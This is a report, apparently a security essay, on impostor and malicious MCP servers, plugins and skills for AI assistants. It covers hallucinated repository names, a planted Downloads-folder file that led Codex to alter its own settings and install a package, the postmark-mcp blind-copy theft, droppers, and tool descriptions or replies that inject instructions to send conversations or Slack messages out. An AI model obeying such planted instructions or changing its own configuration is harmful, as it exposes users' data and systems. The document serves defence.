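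Models also make up names, and they do so predictably. Every GitHub address includes the name of the project's owner, but people usually remember only the project. When a user asks an assistant to fetch a project by name, the model has to fill in the owner. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found that the models they studied invented the owner for 92% of recent popular repositories. The same wrong answers recur, even across different models, so an attacker can find out what they are and register one before any user makes the request. The researchers call this attack "HalluSquatting".

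The researchers tested this by planting their own repositories and skills. The coding assistant Cursor fetched the planted repository in 7 of 20 attempts, and Windsurf, a competitor, did so in all 20. OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant, fetched a planted skill in 8 to 10 of 10 attempts, depending on the model behind it. The attack works only if the assistant also follows the instructions hidden inside. Both steps succeeded in 20% to 65% of attempts with the coding assistants and in 40% to 100% with OpenClaw and two similar programs.

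The researchers had selected these projects as promising targets, so the results don't show the odds for an average request. Successors to the models have also come out since. Spira and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing. If a publisher distributes an MCP server through a GitHub repository, the same kind of mistake could lead an assistant to a twin.

*Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) gives a sense of how many names an attacker would need. Some invented skill names came up in as many as 7.8 out of 10 repetitions, and models from different companies invented the same ones. In an experiment with seven setups, the 500 most common invented names accounted for 57% of all recommendations of nonexistent skills. The researchers then published a harmless placeholder skill under one of these names. Claude Code, running in a sandbox, recommended the skill, and when they told it to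 go ahead, it found the skill on GitHub and installed it.

A user can avoid this trap by giving the assistant the full address from the company's own website. But even official documentation can contain a bad name. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports on researchers who checked 6,214 websites belonging to large companies, technology firms and defence contractors. On 120 of the sites, text files provided for AI assistants to read pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered.

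The researchers registered some of the names and published packages that reported back when installed. The first signal from a Fortune 500 company arrived in under an hour, and a few dozen more followed. Claude, OpenAI's Codex and an assistant called Hermes had all installed such packages. The assistants had followed real documentation that contained the error, so an assistant that trusted only official sources would have made the same mistake.

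### Installation without an informed decision

Sometimes the user never chooses the integration. Salt Security (2024) described a flaw that allowed this in ChatGPT plugins, an early type of integration. ChatGPT sent users to a plugin's website to approve the connection and receive a code, then installed the plugin once it had the code. It did not check that the user installing the plugin was the one who had approved it, so an attacker could obtain a code for a malicious plugin and send it to someone else in a link. According to SecurityWeek, one click on that link installed the plugin with the attacker's credentials.

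Once installed, the plugin might have received any message the user wrote to ChatGPT. Salt Security's researchers also found two flaws that let attackers take over accounts at genuine plugins. The companies involved fixed all three flaws, and Salt Security saw no sign that anyone had exploited them. OpenAI stopped new plugin installations on 19 March 2024 and shut down the remaining plugins on 9 April, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Plugins Are Handy, But They Could Give Bad Actors Unbridled Access*.

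Coding assistants have since created another possibility, because they can edit their own settings. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes an attack that the company Forever Security stopped on a customer's computer and made public in October 2026. A coding assistant had tried to install a malicious npm package. Its instructions came from a text file in the Downloads folder, disguised as engineering guidelines. Developers use such files to give assistants instructions for a project, and Codex follows them in any folder it trusts, which includes Downloads once the user has worked there.

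Websites can save a file to Downloads without asking. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the researchers suspect that the rogue file came from a compromised site, but they couldn't determine how it arrived.

They then reproduced the attack in an isolated virtual machine. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that, whatever task they gave Codex in that folder, it first added a server called "project tools" to its own settings and then installed the package. The attack worked in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless substitute for the malware. The new entry applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session loaded the attacker's server, in any project.

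Claude Code was harder to fool. The researchers had to write a different file, which got Claude Code to send its traffic through a server they controlled about half the time. This exposed the user's login token but did not add an integration, so the two success rates measure different attacks.

"Project tools" is a borderline evil twin because it didn't imitate a particular product, and its generic name would have meant little to a user. But Codex wrongly treated it as part of the project and permanently added it to the settings on the user's behalf. Forever Security documents only one real attack, on one machine, but the opportunity is much more common because half of its customers run coding assistants in their Downloads folders at least occasionally. The researchers don't expect a patch, since Codex followed the file as its designers intended.

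## What a connected evil twin can receive and do

Once connected to an assistant, a working evil twin does the job the user installed it for and misuses the requests it receives, so it has to wait for the assistant to use it. A dropper, security researchers' term for a program that delivers malware, can attack the computer directly as soon as it starts, whether or not it also works as an integration.

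Asking the user before each action can limit a working twin, because the assistant sends the twin nothing from the conversation until it calls one of the twin's tools. A user who declines to send an email keeps that email from the twin. Asking is useless against a dropper, which is already running when the assistant first asks to use it. Working twins can be local or remote, but droppers have to be local because a remote server's code runs on its developer's machines.

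### How postmark-mcp copied email

Companies use Postmark, a service from ActiveCampaign, to send password resets, receipts and newsletters. ActiveCampaign was developing an MCP server for it on GitHub when another developer copied the code and uploaded it to npm under the same name, postmark-mcp, according to Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025). Postmark had not published its own server on npm, so anyone who looked there found only the copy. The publisher looked legitimate, with 31 other packages on npm and a linked GitHub profile that seemed to belong to a real software engineer in Paris.

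The copy offered the same four tools as the original: sending an email, sending one from a template, listing the templates and fetching delivery statistics. For about 15 versions it did nothing else. Version 1.0.16 then added one line that blind-copied outgoing messages to an outside address. The security company Koi noticed the change and, on 25 September 2025, reported the copy as the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

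Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) reproduces the code of version 1.0.18, which shows what happened when an assistant sent an email:

1. The assistant filled in the recipient, subject and text, plus optional details such as attachments. The tool had no input for blind copies.
2. The server built the message from these inputs and added the hidden recipient itself.
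3. It passed the message to the real Postmark service, using the user's own Postmark token, and Postmark sent it to both addresses.
4. The server told the assistant that the email had been sent, and gave Postmark's message number, the intended recipient and the subject.

Everything in that reply was true. The assistant could not detect the extra recipient because the address was never in the inputs it wrote or the result it read.

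An approval prompt would not have revealed the blind copy either, because a user who checked every email before it went out would have seen the right recipient and the right text. They could have limited the damage by refusing to send anything confidential through the server, but only if they already had doubts about it. The evidence was in Postmark's records, so Koi and Snyk both told users to search their email logs for blind copies to the attacker's domain.

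Koi writes that the server copied every email, but in the code Snyk published, only the plain send tool adds the hidden recipient. The template tool doesn't, so a company that sent all its password resets from templates may not have leaked any of them, at least through that version.

### How long the clean versions lasted

Koi warns that a tool like this can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious, and says postmark-mcp was part of developers' daily work by the time it did. The package records show a much shorter history. Snyk's timeline dates version 1.0.0 to 15 September 2025 and the last version, 1.0.18, to 17 September. The Hacker News also dates the first upload to 15 September, and the malicious version, 1.0.16, to 17 September. ReversingLabs' package record, *postmark-mcp*, lists version 1.0.9 as 14 days old in a copy saved on 29 September, which also points to 15 September.

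The releases therefore stayed clean for about two days. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) confirms that version 1.0.16 was the first malicious one but gives no release dates.

Postmark said the attacker "built trust over 15 versions." The number is right, but all 15 came out within two days, which is too short a time to establish a track record. Someone who saw only the version number may have assumed there was one. The publisher's older account and other packages probably did more to reassure people.

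The package was on npm for about ten days and was malicious for roughly the last eight, so many users probably never had a clean version. Pinning could have protected only those who installed the package in the first two days.

### How many emails it took

Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day were going to the attacker, and called this a "guestimate". Only one of the inputs is a count:

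| Input | Koi's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads per week | 1,500 | A count of downloads, which may include repeats and automated systems |
| Share in active use | 20% | A guess, which Koi considers conservative |
| Organisations per active download | 1 | An unstated assumption |
| Emails per organisation per day | 10 to 50 | A guess |

Twenty per cent of 1,500 organisations is 300. If each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, together they would send 3,000 to 15,000.

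The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total. With that total instead of the weekly figure, the same guesses give about 329 organisations and 3,300 to 16,400 emails a day. The two results are close because the package existed for little more than a week. The total rules out a steady 1,500 new downloads every week for months, which readers could easily infer from Koi's account.

The assumption that 20% of downloads led to active use matters far more. If the share were only 2%, there would have been about 33 organisations and 330 to 1,650 emails a day. A share that low is plausible because automated downloads may have inflated the count, as with FakeGit. The version numbers allow for up to 19 releases in three days, and an automated system might have fetched each one separately.

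Koi's chief technology officer spoke of thousands upon thousands of stolen emails. That could be true, but nobody has published a count of the messages that reached the attacker's address or named an organisation that lost any.

### Malware that runs at launch

Apiiro reported two fake cryptocurrency servers on 26 November 2026 in *MIOU: Malicious GitHub MCP Servers Install the Beretta Stealer*. Both were droppers that posed as tools for Lighter and Aster, exchanges whose traders earn points towards token giveaways, and offered to check a user's trading volume, points and eligibility. Users had to copy a server from GitHub themselves and add it to an assistant such as Claude, Cursor or Cline, according to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026).

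Apiiro tried this on an isolated Windows machine. When the server started, code attached to its main function launched a hidden background task. Before the assistant called any tools, the server installed the components it needed, downloaded an encrypted program about 18 seconds in, and loaded it into memory. On a later start, it reached the same point in about seven seconds.

The downloaded program was Beretta, which steals stored data. According to ThreatRoundup, it targets about 200 browsers, wallets and other applications, including the password manager KeePass and the messaging services Telegram and Discord. The attack also installed a clipboard hijacker disguised as part of Microsoft's Edge browser. When the user copied a cryptocurrency address, the hijacker replaced it with one of its 23 built-in addresses, so that a payment would go to the attackers. The hijacker was a separate file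 with its own way of starting, so removing the server from the assistant's settings would not have removed it.

The assistant started a program that the user had told it to start, and the program ran with the user's privileges. The attackers did not exploit a flaw in the assistant or plant instructions for the model. The exposure came from adding the server to the settings, so choosing "always ask" for every tool would not have prevented or delayed the infection.

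The 23 addresses received about $49,900 at 16 November prices, after Apiiro excluded transfers between the attackers' own wallets. It is unclear how much of this the two fake servers earned, because the same operation had 36 live repositories on GitHub when Apiiro reported it, and the others offered things like trading bots and wallet tools. The total also leaves out anything the attackers took by other means. Three further wallets were emptied within three minutes of receiving just enough money to cover transaction fees, which Apiiro takes as a sign that the attackers had their keys. Apiiro did not say how many victims there were.

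Some packages act even earlier, running a script during installation whether or not the user ever connects them to an assistant. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) covers mcp-server-postgres, which imitated the official server for the Postgres database and sent out the computer's name and other data when installed. OSV published this record one minute after the one for mcp-server-github, and both packages started the same kind of script. A third package, mcp-server-pg, read files about the user's identity and configuration and sent out what it found, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-6922* (2026).

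Malicious servers that run at launch don't have to impersonate anything. Korolevski (2025), in *3 Malicious MCP servers found on PyPI*, describes three on the main public catalogue of Python packages, downloaded about 1,600 times in total. They gave an outsider remote control of the computer. Their README said that they could run system commands and would connect to a specified address at start-up. Korolevski suspects this disclosure was meant to make the behaviour look innocent. The account doesn't show that they copied a genuine integration, so they were not evil twins.

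### Twins that do both

A twin can work properly for the assistant while attacking the machine. In late July 2026, an attacker published "improved" copies of popular skills and plugins for Claude Code. Clubic's *De faux plugins pour Claude Code volent des mots de passe* reports that the copies kept the functions of the originals but included a hidden Windows program that installed a password stealer.

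The copies started their hidden programs at different points. In the fake version of a tool called agents-council, the program started each time the assistant called the tool. Refusing the first call would have blocked that route, but nothing about the request would have given the user a reason to refuse. With ponytail-improved, a copy of a skill that encourages the assistant to write less code, running the installation command was enough to start the program.

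The security company AIR counted 487 GitHub repositories connected with this campaign, including 413 copies of the fake tools. Infobae's *Alertan sobre plugins falsos de Claude Code que esconden troyanos* (2026) notes that this count doesn't measure how many people or computers were infected.

### Conversations and credentials

The host is supposed to keep MCP servers from reading the whole conversation, but a malicious server can obtain it by including instructions for the model to send it. In April 2025 the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this with a tool that appeared to check spelling and compliance. The tool's description contained an instruction to pass along the entire conversation whenever a certain everyday phrase came up. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* explains that the host loads tool descriptions as soon as it connects, so the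 instruction is in place before the user asks for anything.

The trigger phrase helps the attacker because a tool that the assistant rarely calls is less likely to attract attention. The phrase can also limit the tool to the most valuable conversations. Trail of Bits suggests that an attacker could have the model check for text formatted like a bank account number or a secret key. People often paste keys into a chat when they need technical help, and a tool that stays installed could collect them for weeks or months.

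An approval prompt is more likely to help a user catch this attack than the postmark-mcp one. The stolen text is part of the tool's inputs, so a host that shows inputs in full would show the user a spelling check that contains the whole conversation. The prompt offers no protection if the user has given the tool standing approval or approves without looking. Trail of Bits doesn't report how often the attack worked or which models it tried, so the demonstration shows that the method is possible but not how likely it is to work with a current assistant.

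A twin's publisher can also ask for less data. *When MCP Servers Attack* gives the example of a restaurant booking tool that asks for personal health information on the pretext of avoiding allergies. If the user has mentioned an illness earlier in the conversation, the model may pass it to the tool. Such a request is harder to recognise as theft because it has a half-reasonable explanation.

Credentials can be easier to get than conversations, because a copy can ask for whatever key or token the genuine integration needs. The postmark-mcp package read the user's Postmark token, which it needed to send email, from its settings at start-up. The code Snyk published uses the token only to contact Postmark, but the publisher could have sent it elsewhere with another small change. Anyone using a stolen token directly would also bypass the assistant's approval prompts. Snyk therefore advised users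 to replace the token, even though the known theft involved only email.

### Data from other integrations

MCP servers are not supposed to read one another's data either, but the model can pass data between them. The security company Praetorian demonstrates this in *MCP Server Security*. It connected Claude to the official Slack integration, which gives the assistant access to a company's workplace messages, and to a malicious local server that looked like a tool for analysing conversations.

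Researchers asked Claude to fetch a user's direct messages and analyse them with a fake tool on a malicious server. Claude read the messages through the genuine Slack integration and passed them to the server as inputs. The server then copied them to a Slack workspace that the researchers controlled, while the user saw only a helpful analysis. The server's tool descriptions emphasised the need for as much data as possible, and Claude went back to Slack for more messages before sending them to the server.

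Claude had permission to read the Slack messages, and the user had asked for them. The fake tool received them without having access to Slack, and nobody had to break into the genuine integration. A twin can therefore receive data from services that its own permissions don't cover, and the twin's permission screen would not show this.

Praetorian notes that users often set read-only tools to "always allow" because they seem harmless. That setting would let Claude fetch the Slack messages without asking. If the fake tool also had standing approval, the whole theft could happen without a permission prompt. The user's request in the demonstration named the malicious tool, so the demonstration doesn't show how often Claude would have sent Slack messages to the tool on its own initiative.

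The researchers also hid a coded command in a Slack message. When Claude passed the message to the malicious server, the server decoded the command and opened the computer's calculator, a standard harmless way to prove that an attacker can run programs. A local server can already run any code its publisher puts in it, but the Slack message gave the attacker a way to send new commands later through a service the company trusts. To use this method, an attacker would have to get a message into the company's Slack workspace.

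The twin can also influence the user's genuine integrations. In an example from *When MCP Servers Attack*, a tool saves a memo as requested, but its reply includes an instruction for the model to email the contents to an outside address. If the model follows it, the user's genuine email integration sends the message. An investigating company would find that its approved email software had sent the memo, and would have to look at the preceding tool call to find out why.

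A twin's reply can also deceive the user more directly. Praetorian built a tool that added false IT support details or a malicious link to its correct answers. The user received these additions from an assistant they trusted.

### A 2025 test of 12 malicious servers

*When MCP Servers Attack*, a September 2025 paper by researchers in Singapore and Beijing, reports how often attacks like these succeed. The researchers built 12 malicious servers, one for each category of attack they had identified, and installed them locally. They tested the servers in three host applications: Claude Desktop, the code editor Cursor, and a simple assistant they had built with the open-source toolkit fast-agent. The models were GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran each attack 15 times on every combination of host and model that supported it, always in a new conversation. They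 counted an attack as successful if it had its intended effect without the host or model stopping it.

| Where the malicious part was | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Settings used to launch the server | 100% |
| Start-up code | 100% |
| Code inside a tool | 100% |
| Text returned by a tool | 100% |
| Name and description of the server | 94% |
| Name and description of a tool | 89.3% |

Start-up code and code inside a tool run without the model ever reading them, so repeating the test 15 times with different models adds little, and a more capable model wouldn't have changed the 100% results. Those results mean that none of the hosts checked whether a server's code matched its stated purpose. The Apiiro droppers belong with the start-up attacks, and postmark-mcp with the attacks inside a tool.

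The model does matter when the attack consists of text. The category closest to an evil twin is misleading server names and descriptions. The researchers' example is a server called "official-paypal-server", which a model might choose over PayPal's real one. Attacks in this category always worked in Claude Desktop and Cursor, but only two times in three with Gemini 2.5 Pro in the fast-agent assistant.

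Misleading tool descriptions worked against GPT-4o every time in the fast-agent assistant and never in Cursor. The researchers suspected that the standing instructions each application gives the model caused the difference. When they put Cursor's instructions into the fast-agent assistant, the success rate fell from 100% to 6.7%. Cursor's instructions did not protect every model, though, and the same attack nearly always worked in Cursor with the other models.

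The researchers also tested attacks through resources, which are documents or other data that a server offers to the assistant. Across the five models, misleading descriptions led the model to select a malicious resource in 66.7% of attempts. The rate was 100% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but 13.3% for o3, which usually selected no resource. Some of o3's responses included doubts about authenticity.

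The paper's average success rate for attacks that add instructions to a server's ready-made prompts appears to be wrong. The paper gives 46.7%, but its six individual results average 61.1%. The mistake doesn't affect the other categories.

All five models now have successors, so the rates for misleading text may not hold for current assistants. The findings about code will probably hold for longer, because they depend on whether hosts inspect or confine the programs they start. The Apiiro test in November 2026 suggests that a local server's start-up code could still run unchecked more than a year later.

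The researchers then generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each category, and ran two security scanners on them. One scanner, mcp-scan, caught four, all of which had malicious tool descriptions, the main thing it examines. It missed every server with malicious code inside a tool, the category that includes postmark-mcp. Snyk nonetheless recommended mcp-scan, its own product, in its article on postmark-mcp, while acknowledging that the attack was in the code. Mcp-scan also has to launch a server to examine it, so a dropper's malicious start-up code runs before the scan is finished.

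The other scanner, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, used a language model to read the settings and source code. It was good at finding malicious launch commands and injected code but much worse at finding subtly misleading text. Each scan took about ten minutes and cost around 50 cents, and results could vary between runs.

Scanners were still missing fakes in late 2026. Clubic reports that on 26 November the skills directory skills.sh listed a malicious copy of ponytail with passing results from three security scanners, including Snyk's. The copy was still listed three days later, according to Infobae. Trail of Bits had bypassed all three scanners that June using simple techniques.

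## Why an approval can outlast what was approved

Even an accurate scan covers only the software that existed when it ran, and the same is true of an administrator's review or a user's look at a permission screen. The assistant may then use the integration for months, and the approval stays in force even if the publisher changes the software. Security engineers call this gap between checking and using a "time-of-check to time-of-use" problem. It undermines the second assumption behind a standing approval, that the integration will stay as it was.

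### What can change, and who can see it

According to Shen and colleagues, a publisher can pass a security review and then change the tool descriptions, the server's code or address, or the software it depends on. The set of tools, the scopes and the owner can also change. Some of these changes are much easier to see than others.

| What changes | What the client can see | What the user can see |
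|---|---|---|
| Code on a remote server | Only the results it returns | Nothing |
| Code of a local server | The new files, if it checks them | A new version number, if they look for one |
| Tool descriptions and inputs | The full new text | Nothing, unless the client points it out |
| The set of tools | The full new list | New entries in the settings, or a prompt when the assistant first uses one |
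| Scopes | The new request | A new consent screen |
| Network address | The address it connects to, but not where the server sends data next | The address in the settings, if the product shows it |
| Owner | Nothing | Nothing, unless the new owner announces it |

The client can catch a rewritten description because it fetches the descriptions itself. MCP also lets a server announce that its tools have changed. But *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026), which describes the version of MCP that still began with a handshake, found nothing in that version that makes a client ask for consent again. A malicious publisher can also omit the announcement, and the client would then notice the change only if it fetched the tool list again and compared it with the old one.

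According to *ETDI* (2025), some clients ask for approval only the first time a user encounters a tool, and they recognise the tool by its name or identifier. A tool that keeps the same name or identifier therefore stays approved, even if its description now gives the model different instructions.

Code on a remote server is the hardest thing to check, even for a large directory like OpenAI's. According to the *Remote MCP server review requirements*, OpenAI periodically fetches a public plugin's tool definitions, compares them with the published ones, and holds back new or changed definitions until they pass automated checks. But tool calls go to the publisher's live server, and OpenAI keeps a copy of the definitions but not of the server's code. It tells developers that server changes take effect before a scan can discover or approve them. A "send email" tool could therefore keep the same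 definition while its code started copying every message, as postmark-mcp's did.

OpenAI also doesn't let a published plugin move to a different host, so the developer has to submit a new plugin. This stops a publisher from quietly redirecting ChatGPT to another server, but the server at the approved address can still forward data anywhere. The publisher can also sell that server without changing its address.

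### Alexa skills that changed after certification

Amazon had the same problem with Alexa. It tested each skill before admitting it to the store, and developers had to have a skill certified again if they later changed the phrases it recognised, but not if they changed only the code on the server.

Lentzsch and colleagues demonstrated the danger with their own trip-planning Alexa skill. Amazon certified a version that created an itinerary. The researchers then changed the code so that the skill asked for the user's phone number, supposedly to text them the itinerary. Ruhr-Universität Bochum, where some of the researchers worked, reported that Amazon had confirmed some of the study's findings and was working on countermeasures.

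Le, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Alexa, is the skill always safe?* that Amazon also tested skills after publication. They published three harmless skills and then changed them to ask for personal information without a good reason. Amazon removed all three, but only after seven days. Another five lasted about a week. Some altered skills got past the later tests too, and one stayed in the store for several months until the researchers withdrew it.

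Le and colleagues also reproduce a customer's complaint that a real skill, The Bartender, had worked properly before it began asking for a phone number. One review isn't enough to tell why the developer changed it. That customer heard the question and could refuse to answer, whereas postmark-mcp users had no sign that anything had changed.

*When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On* (2022) argues that Amazon and Google should recertify skills whenever they change, and suggests running skills on the platforms' own machines to make changes detectable. Updates would be slower because developers would have to wait for each certification. Hosting alone would not be enough, because the trip planner's code was already running on Amazon's cloud service when the researchers changed it.

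### How often integrations change

The security company PromptArmor tracked integrations in the Claude and ChatGPT directories from mid-May to the end of June 2026. Its *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* reports that 931 of 2,517 integrations (37%) changed in some way.

| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| New tools in existing integrations | 1,686 |
| Rewritten tool descriptions | 1,127 |
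| Tools that changed what inputs they accept | 664 |
| Integrations that began giving the model general instructions | 283 |
| New OAuth scopes | 86 |
| Integrations that changed the address they communicate over | 50 |
| Wholly read-only integrations that gained tools for writing | 21 |
| Single tools that went from read-only to writing | 12 |

These were ordinary product changes. PromptArmor reports no attacks, and its examples are well-known companies adding features. Dropbox's integration grew from 8 tools to 24, and the number that could write data rose from 3 to 10. Slack's gained tools for creating channels, inviting people and deleting messages. New tools also appeared steadily, between 185 and 300 in each full week.

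The 283 integrations with general instructions are a special case, because ChatGPT's developer had only just added the field that made such instructions possible. No integration used it in early May. Someone who connected one of these integrations in April had therefore approved something that could not yet instruct the model in this way. Most publishers use the field to help the assistant work with their tools. Aleph uses it to tell the assistant to send feedback whenever a tool gives a bad result, and PromptArmor points out that the feedback could include sensitive data the user was working with.

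PromptArmor sells a service that monitors such changes, and its headline figure of one change every nine minutes is the weakest in the study. That rate would mean about 6,700 changes in six weeks, but the listed categories total only about 3,900, and some overlap. The company also seems to count each tool separately. Zscaler, for example, added 122 tools in one day, which an administrator might reasonably treat as one update.

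The 37% is more useful, but the share may be higher for integrations that were listed throughout. The two directories together held 1,442 integrations in early May, so many of the 2,517 must have joined partway through, and PromptArmor watched those for less than six weeks.

A bigger limitation is that PromptArmor compared what integrations publish about themselves. It did not see the code on their servers, so it would have missed a hidden line like the one in postmark-mcp. The count of read-only integrations that gained tools for writing also relies partly on labels. In ChatGPT, the publisher's server supplies these labels and OpenAI checks them, but a dishonest publisher has an incentive to leave "read-only" in place.

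Change looks just as common over longer periods. For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 9,273 versions of 515 MCP servers, about 18 each. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. Someone who had approved only the first version of each server would now find fewer than half of the original tools unchanged.

An approval can outlast the server as well. Liu and colleagues tested 1,869 remote servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. When a server stops working, its entry stays in the user's settings. If the publisher also let the address lapse, someone else could register it and receive the assistant's calls. Most of the failures in the study were server errors and rejected requests, so the addresses were probably still in use.

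### How routine changes hide a malicious one

At PromptArmor's rate, a company with 30 integrations would see about 11 of them change in six weeks, some more than once. An administrator alerted to each change would see many clearer descriptions and new features, get used to accepting them, and could then accept a malicious update that came with the same explanation.

Sorting the changes by seriousness would help. Only 21 integrations, less than 1% of those tracked, went from read-only to write access, so an administrator could examine every such case. But a twin may do harm without such a conspicuous change. A fake email integration can send email from the day the user approves it, and its publisher can start copying messages without adding a tool, requesting a scope or altering the description. Shen and colleagues also warn of gradual drift, in which a publisher makes a series of small changes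 that would each look harmless.

Many users don't think of this kind of attack. In the mock-directory study, participants first looked for malicious servers. Song and colleagues then told them which ones were malicious and asked how each attack worked. Of the 12 people who had found at least one malicious server, five could explain the tool poisoning, but only one could explain the rug pull. This makes sense, because users can find tool poisoning in the version on the screen, whereas the harmful part of a rug pull may not exist yet.

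### How access continues without a new decision

Developers have a good reason to want refresh tokens, which renew access without another consent screen. Without them, according to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may lose access when the original authorisation expires, and users may have to sign in again. OpenAI therefore advises developers to make sure their sign-in systems issue these tokens, typically through a scope called "offline_access".

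A refresh token is more dangerous when a twin's publisher holds it. Suppose a user has let a fake email integration read their mailbox, and the email service has issued the integration a refresh token. The publisher can then keep reading the mail even when the user never opens the assistant. The email service checks whether the token is valid and what it covers, but not whether the software using it is still the version the user approved. The publisher could rewrite the entire program and keep access until someone ends the grant.

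Saved permissions remove a different decision, whether to approve each action. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists "Always allow" among the choices an approval prompt can offer, so a user who only wants to finish one task may approve all the later ones too. OpenAI doesn't offer this option to members of company workspaces or for actions that need extra safety review. A milder choice, "Allow low-risk actions", also covers future actions through the same account.

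In organisations that use Claude, an owner can choose "Always allow" for a whole category of an integration's tools, such as the read-only ones. Anthropic says that once a user has connected an app, Claude can use it in a conversation without being asked when it seems relevant. A user can therefore forget about an integration that Claude still uses.

Automatic updates then let new software run under the old permission. Launch programs such as npx can download a local server's newest version every time it starts. For plugins in ChatGPT's public directory, a changed tool definition automatically replaces the old one once it passes the checks. OpenAI used to be stricter. Earlier in 2026, jbrodriguez asked on OpenAI's developer forum, in *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, why a small change to one tool description hadn't reached ChatGPT. Someone who appeared to be OpenAI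 staff replied that even this change needed a new submission and review.

ChatGPT still freezes the tools of custom servers that a company adds to its own workspace. Changes take effect only after an administrator reviews and publishes them. The administrator can see how existing actions have changed, and new actions stay off until someone enables them. This makes altered descriptions much easier to catch, but OpenAI does not alert administrators when changes need review. The freeze also covers only the tools and their inputs, so the developer can still change the server's code.

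### Whether people remember what they approved

If users regularly reviewed their integrations, these features would matter less. Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, studied how people handle similar access. They surveyed 432 people, then had 214 of them install a browser extension that read Google's list of the apps connected to their accounts, so they could compare participants' memories with the record.

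Of these 214 people, 143 had at least one connected app. The apps had held access for an average of 285 days. Half had held it for 142 days or less, but one had held it for almost seven years. The researchers showed each person up to three of their own apps:

- 33% could not recall authorising at least one of them.
- 49% had not known that at least one of them could access data in their Google account.
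- 80% said they rarely or never reviewed which apps had access.
- 43% wanted to remove at least one app from their full list.

Time doesn't seem to explain the forgetting. People recalled their newest app slightly less often than their oldest (74% versus 81%), although the difference was not statistically significant. Some may not have paid attention when they approved the app. One participant said of the consent screen, "It was a pop up so I didn't consider it much at all." Others had deleted an app from their phone and were surprised that it still had access to their account.

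Balash and colleagues also asked what people consider before granting access. Most (83%) said they thought about how secure the app was, but only 48% considered whether it would notify them of changes. That factor matters most for a rug pull, but it ranked lowest of the five in the survey.

These surveys are from 2021, and the participants were younger than the general population. The most common permission they had granted was for managing their activity in Google Play games, which gives people little reason to review it regularly. They might monitor an assistant that can read their work email more closely. However, the researchers warn that participants may have exaggerated how much they remembered and how willing they were to remove apps, so the problem could be worse than the surveys suggest.

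### The case for leaving approvals in place

The obvious remedy is to ask users for approval more often. In the Google study, 53% agreed that apps should seek approval every time they accessed the account, and 27% disagreed.

People who face such prompts tend to stop reading them. Of the 20 people Song and colleagues interviewed, nine said they stopped looking closely at warnings and permission requests after the first few uses. Five routinely switched on automatic approval. One developer with a security background, the only participant to identify all four malicious servers in the mock directory, might read the first few prompts but would then "just approve everything by default." Twenty interviews can't show how common the habit is, but they suggest that expertise doesn't prevent it. An assistant can call dozens of tools within minutes, and few people would read every prompt at that pace.

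Freezing an integration also has drawbacks. A user who stays on an old version keeps the security flaws that updates would fix, as with the archived GitHub server that coding assistants still install. Frozen definitions can also stop working when the live server changes. Shay-NoodleSeed, in *MCP App updates / notification*, complained that after an update an app stops working until the user reconnects it, and that many users assume it is broken. Full reviews also take time. In *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, a developer reports waiting about two weeks for approval of an update. If a security fix needed the same review, users would remain exposed until it was approved.

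Standing approvals are therefore reasonable for honest integrations, as long as the user has to renew them now and then. When Balash and colleagues asked how often people would want to reapprove their apps, 59% chose once a year and 29% once a month. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a personality quiz had collected data from millions of users and their friends, Facebook made apps' access expire periodically unless users authorised it again.

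An assistant could also ask for approval again whenever an integration gains a new capability, which is one use for signed tool definitions. If it asked only when a read-only integration gained its first tool for writing, then judging by PromptArmor's figures, a user with ten integrations would see about one such prompt a year, which is rare enough for people to read it. This prompt would not stop a fake email integration that could send mail from the start. A user who had already mistaken the fake for the real integration would also probably approve it again.

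## How directories and administrators approve integrations

Many integrations go through a directory or a company administrator before users see them, so a reviewer may catch an evil twin first. The reviewer can check whether the publisher is genuine, whether the tool works, and whether it is safe.

An integration that passes one of these checks can still fail the others. The early versions of postmark-mcp, for example, could have passed a functional test and a code scan, but not a check of the publisher. A genuine company can also release an integration that doesn't work or has a serious security flaw.

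The main approval processes differ in how far they cover each question:

| Process | Who decides | Is the publisher genuine? | Does the tool work? | Is it safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open directory | Often nobody | Often no check | Often no check | Often no check |
| Claude directory, Community label | Anthropic's automatic scan | Mostly the publisher's own statements | The publisher confirms having run every tool | Scan for policy compliance |
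| Claude directory, Verified label | Anthropic's reviewers | Reviewers also look at whose service the server calls | Reviewers test each tool | Policy review, but no security audit |
| ChatGPT directory | OpenAI's review team | Verified identity and control of the server's domain | Reviewers work from the publisher's test cases | Automated scans and policy review |
| Company allowlist | An administrator | Whatever the administrator checks | Whatever the administrator tests | Whatever the administrator examines |

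### What Anthropic's labels mean

Anyone on a paid Claude plan can submit a remote MCP server to Anthropic's directory. Anthropic automatically checks each submission against its policy and, by default, lists the server under a Community label. A person reviews only some submissions. The entry requirements used to be stricter. In July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Submitting to the Connectors Directory*, a publisher needed a Team or Enterprise organisation and usually had to be one of its owners. Even then, a Team subscription did not prove the publisher's identity.

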